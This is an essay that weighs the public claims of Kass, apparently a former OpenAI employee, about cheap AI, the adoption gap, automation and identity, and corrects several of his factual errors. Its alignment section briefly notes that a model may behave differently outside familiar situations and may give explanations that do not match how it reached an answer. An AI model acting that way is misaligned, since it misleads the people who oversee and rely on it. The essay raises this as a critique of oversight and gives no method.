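Kass says he first set out the idea in a paper he wrote with a colleague at OpenAI. Yicai's *AI降临* (2026), a Chinese business broadcaster's report of an interview with him, dates the paper to 2021. Kass gave the same year in Young and Profiting's *Should You Be Scared of AI?*, where he called it a theory. Neither interview names the co-author. It may have been Boris Power, who demonstrated GPT-3 with Kass, but that is a guess. Kass's newsletter has the same title as the paper, but Reletter's *Unmetered Intelligence*, a directory listing, gives the newsletter's age as two years, so the paper must have come first. No public copy of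 the paper has turned up, so the argument is known only from later interviews, and it is unclear how much of it Kass had worked out before ChatGPT.

Kass told TechNode (2025), a technology news site, that water, food, electricity and internet access were all once scarce. He remembers waiting ten minutes for a dial-up connection, whereas many people in India now pay less than $7 a month for unlimited access. He expects intelligence to become abundant too. He told Young and Profiting that this would not make everyone brilliant, any more than a gym membership makes people fit.

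Falling prices support part of this. In Super Data Science's *Unmetered Intelligence is Heralding the Next Renaissance* (2026), the host, Krohn, said that a given level of AI ability costs one two-hundredth of what it did two years earlier, which is about a fourteenfold drop each year. Kass added that he can run Kimi K2, a Chinese model, on his own desktop computer, so data centre owners cannot decide who gets to use AI.

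But a lower price per task does not guarantee a lower bill. A company that pays 200 times less for each task but runs 500 times as many will spend 2.5 times as much in total, so it will still watch its spending. Kass himself told Yicai that a long-term shortage of computing power is one of the main trends in AI. So far, the evidence that intelligence is getting cheap is stronger than the evidence that people will stop metering it.

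Kass thinks cheap intelligence will change what people value in one another. At a ceremony honouring his father, an oncologist, a patient recalled that three specialists had given her the same prognosis and recommended the same treatment. So bedside manner, she said, was "no longer a feature. It's the product." Kass concluded that if cancer medicine could become a commodity, any profession could, and that compassion and courage would matter more than being the smartest person in the room. He says something similar has already happened in wealth management, where clients used to choose managers for their returns and now fire them for not answering the phone.

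The story supports the narrower conclusion that shared expertise cannot set one specialist apart from another. Specialists often agree because they know the same research and follow the same guidelines. Patients still depend on that expertise, and few would stay with a kind doctor who kept getting the treatment wrong.

### The Renaissance and the adoption gap

Kass compares the present to the Renaissance partly because progress then came in art, science and politics at once, and ordinary people began to think they could do more with their lives. Another reason is that people who lived through the plagues of the late Middle Ages could reasonably think the world was ending, yet the Renaissance followed. Kass admits that the parallel is imperfect and that the Renaissance also brought deadlier wars. There is some comfort in knowing that pessimists have been wrong before, but that isn't evidence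 that they are wrong about AI.

Kass is less careful about the history of printing. He told Super Data Science that the Church made Gutenberg's press illegal for a couple of hundred years. Church authorities censored books, but they did not ban printing. Gutenberg printed indulgences for the Church in the 1450s, and by 1500 printers were working in more than 200 European towns. Later in the interview, Kass better explains the press's slow effect by saying that most people could not read.

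The mistake matters because he uses the period to explain what he calls the adoption gap, the distance between what a technology can do and what people want or allow it to do. In McKinsey's *How AI could redefine progress and potential*, he blamed the gap during the Renaissance on policy rather than technology. But widespread illiteracy was an obstacle that no change in the law could have removed quickly.

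Kass's interest in adoption goes back to ChatGPT's launch, and his favourite modern example is the driverless car. By his figures, about 45,000 Americans die on the roads each year, yet only 35 per cent of people approve of driverless cars. He thinks people enjoy being in control, do not know how much the cars have improved, and forgive human errors that they would never forgive in a machine. He accepts that this intolerance is often useful, since it also keeps buildings from collapsing.

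Kass told Yicai in July 2026 that the gap between what AI models can do and how much they are used was widening, because models were improving quickly while policy limited their use and many companies did not know how to use them. He also said that companies should judge AI by business results rather than by how many employees use it.

The gap is hard to measure because his term covers reluctant customers, legal barriers, poor management and products that are not yet good enough. Each needs a different remedy. Kass has confused them before, when he at first blamed the executives instead of GPT-3 for his failed demonstrations.

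If the gap persists, newer models may stop mattering. Kass told Young and Profiting that he was about to publish a paper on this, "The Diminishing Model Returns Theory", which argues that people will eventually be too busy absorbing earlier models to care about the next one. He therefore thinks the financial risk in AI lies mainly with frontier companies, which may spend enormous sums for other people's benefit.

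### What people should keep for themselves

Kass does not want to close the gap completely. He uses the term "automation boundary" for the line between what people should automate and what they should keep for themselves. He looks for it by asking people at dinner where they would stop if they could automate everything in their lives. Cooking is the most common first answer, although Kass would happily automate it. Others mention exercise, worship or putting their children to bed.

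Kass distinguishes between "vicious" friction, which technology should remove, and "virtuous" friction, which people learn from. He considers walking two miles for clean water vicious, but drilling a well with a parent virtuous, because the child learns where water comes from.

He also thinks people will hand over more choices to AI than they expect. He watched about 20 shoppers in an expensive Santa Barbara grocery shop, then asked why they had picked a particular water, toothpaste or bag of tortilla chips. About 80 per cent said it was their favourite, but they had typically tried no other. Kass concluded that people have fewer real preferences than they think and will gladly let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for them, choose their groceries. He worries that one company could make everyone's purchases. To prevent this, he proposes an open internet protocol that would let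 people bring their own agents, which would answer only to them.

This helps people think about their own lives, but it is less useful at work, where the employer usually decides what to automate. A translator may love translating and still lose the job to a machine.

### Jobs, income and identity

Kass told McKinsey that he sees three possible futures for work. If companies automate a great deal, the economy booms and society has to decide how to share the gains. If they automate very little, the economy stagnates. He expects the most trouble from a mixture, in which some people lose their jobs while the law protects the jobs of others. He says those who lose out will ask why someone else's job wasn't automated, and the answer will be "Because a politician said it can't be."

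He calls this protection "illegal automation". He told Young and Profiting that he had written a paper documenting 1.5 million American jobs that nobody may legally automate, and put the European figure at 7 million. According to AEI, an American think tank, some laws reserve a task for licensed people, while others require a human to approve a decision, be on site or bear liability. In North Carolina, for example, a federal court upheld a restriction on drone operators because their maps and models counted as surveying, which requires a licence.

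Kass's figure of 1.5 million legally protected jobs seems too small for the importance he gives it. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so this is roughly 1 per cent. Either legal protection will have only a modest effect on which jobs survive, or it covers parts of many more jobs than he counted. He also presents the rules behind this protection mainly as favours to organised groups such as lawyers and ophthalmologists, and says much less about their other purpose of making sure that someone is accountable for mistakes.

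Kass's best-known claim about work is that the coming crisis will be one of identity, not income. He uses the term "identity displacement" for losing one's sense of self when work changes or disappears. Kass (2026) supports the claim with the American dockworkers' strike of October 2024 in *The real cost of job automation isn’t economic, it’s identity*, an extract from his book. He contacted dozens of union members, and seven men agreed to talk off the record. Five thought they could find gainful work outside the union, and four said community was the most important part of the job. Five had fathers, uncles or grandfathers in the union, and five wanted a family member to join. Kass concluded that they feared losing a way of life more than losing a wage.

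Seven volunteers are weak evidence for that conclusion, and a man who can find other work may still expect it to pay less. Kass also writes, wrongly, that the striking union was not asking for higher wages. Fortune (2024) reported that the dispute was over both pay and automation. The tentative deal included a 62 per cent rise over six years, according to Zahn, Deliso and Youn (2024), in *Dockworkers strike suspended, tentative agreement includes 62% pay raise over 6 years*. That is about 8.4 per cent a year. The two sides had still not agreed on automation, as Brice (2024) reported in *The dockworkers’ strike ends for now*, and the dockworkers returned to work under the old contract, which was extended only until 15 January.

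Kass also misquotes a survey. He cites the Pew Research Center for the claim that 51 per cent of Americans consider their job a central part of their identity. In the Pew report, 51 per cent is the share of employees who were highly satisfied with their jobs. *How Americans View Their Jobs* (Horowitz and Parker, 2023) found that 39 per cent of employees considered their job central to their identity and another 34 per cent considered it somewhat important, so Kass is right that work matters to most people's identity.

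But judging by the same survey, dockworkers are an odd example. Among workers with a postgraduate degree, 53 per cent said their job was extremely or very important to their identity, compared with 34 per cent of those without a bachelor's degree. Identity displacement may describe a redundant lawyer better than a redundant docker, who probably has less money to fall back on.

Kass asked the dockworkers who would gain economically from automated ports. They reflexively answered "capitalists", according to Pacific Coast Business Times. Kass argues that everyone would gain, because shipping would become cheaper and more reliable. Both can be right, because the gains and losses differ so much in size. If a dockworker moves from a job that pays $80,000 to one that pays $50,000, while cheaper imports save each household $300 a year, millions of households gain a little and the dockworker is $29,700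 a year worse off.

Kass replies that everyone alive is descended from people whose jobs disappeared to the benefit of all. Later generations did benefit from cheaper cloth, but the weavers who lost their trade did not live to enjoy it. He also expects automation to bring down the cost of living. Yet he says that housing, healthcare and education have become 280 per cent more expensive over the past 30 years, and he blames policy rather than technology. If he is right, automation alone cannot make up for lost wages, because lowering people's biggest bills depends on political reforms that have not happened. He told McKinsey that society would have to distribute the gains, but did not say how.

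### How his forecasts have changed

Kass was less confident about jobs in August 2023. He told the McIntire School of Commerce that it was "hard not to think" there would be a shortfall of jobs within 10 to 15 years. He did not sound alarmed, and imagined 30-hour weeks with more time for volleyball. In the same answer, he predicted "explosions of new jobs" over the next five to ten years.

By May 2025 Kass was telling TechNode that full automation was very unlikely, and that nobody knew how many jobs AI would add. He argued that cheaper goods would leave people with money for things like restaurant meals, which would create work for chefs. But he expected a time when people "can't work anymore" and would miss the purpose more than the pay. In 2026 he told McKinsey, "I think there will be more work."

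He has not explained why he changed his emphasis. He could have made his arguments for new work in 2023, and the period in which he expected a shortfall does not begin until 2033. He now sees a different problem for young professionals. If AI does the routine work of junior lawyers and consultants, they may reach the top without understanding the jobs beneath them. He contrasts them with hotel managers, who run hotels well because most have done every job in the building.

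Some of Kass's other predictions from the 2023 interview can already be checked. He said that OpenAI's model worked in 140 languages and would probably work in a thousand within a year. That appears to have been wrong, since OpenAI had announced no such expansion by August 2024. He also said computer vision was coming "very soon", and ChatGPT began accepting images the next month. But OpenAI had already demonstrated this ability in March, so the prediction took little foresight.

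Kass correctly predicted that AI would come up in a presidential debate, though Kamala Harris mentioned it only briefly in September 2024, when talking about competing with China. His bolder predictions are harder to test. In *Former OpenAI Exec Predicts AI Could Be Last Thing Humans Ever Invent*, Al-Sibai noted that Kass repeatedly admitted how naive he sounded.

### Alignment, explanation and misuse

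Kass told McKinsey that developers are already "pretty good at alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that its makers or users intend. He thinks the harder question is whose values those should be. People disagree about religion, culture and politics, so a system that suits one group will seem misaligned to another. He expects systems aligned to different values to compete.

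People do disagree over values, but Kass gave McKinsey no evidence that developers have the technical problem under control. A model may behave well in situations like those in its training and differently in others. Kass's claim is fair for everyday conversation, where chatbots are far more cooperative than GPT-3 was. It is much weaker for agents that work alone on unfamiliar tasks. Even if everyone agreed on a set of values, developers could not yet be sure that a model would follow them.

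Kass gives no comparable argument about the risk of human extinction. He brought it up himself on Young and Profiting while discussing other dystopian outcomes, but said only that he did not think AI would kill everyone and that the idea had no real scientific basis. He also mocked technologists, particularly AI safety researchers, as poorly placed to discuss the meaning of life, which does not address their arguments.

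Kass takes seriously a world in which "everything works, but we don't know why". People might rely on AI systems for years and then discover that the systems had been working for the wrong reasons. He therefore wants models to explain how they reach their answers. But a model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, and Kass does not say how anyone would check.

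Kass worries most that individuals and small groups with limited resources could misuse AI, for example to steal hundreds of millions of dollars or produce a biological weapon. He told McKinsey that about 91 per cent of people are well-intentioned or do nothing, while roughly 9 per cent are ill-intentioned or antisocial.

He gave no source for the split. It matches a well-known estimate that about 9 per cent of American adults have some kind of personality disorder. If that is where he got it, he misused it, because most of those people are not antisocial. His argument would also work with a much smaller number. If only one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, that would still be about 8,000 people worldwide.

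### What he would have governments do

Kass is most specific about policies that have little to do with AI. He wants denser housing, walkable town centres and protected bike lanes, and thinks local politicians are more likely to deliver them than national ones. He would also remove many of the rules that protect jobs from automation. He admires how China steers AI into schools and hospitals, and says hospital managers there must improve their services every year or lose their jobs.

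On AI itself, he mainly wants governments to avoid discouraging developers. He told Young and Profiting that the European Union had scared off open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run, by making model makers liable for harm. This overstates the EU's AI Act, which gives developers duties, some of which don't apply to open-source models, but doesn't make them generally liable for harm. Kass would rather hold users responsible, as he would with people who misuse chemicals.

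That approach works least well against the danger Kass considers most serious. A developer can monitor a model on its own servers and cut off a suspicious user, but not when someone runs the model on a home computer, a practice Kass welcomes because it improves privacy. Punishing the user after a biological attack would be too late to prevent the harm. Kass says that misuse should be "front and center in the debate", but he has not proposed a specific way to prevent it.
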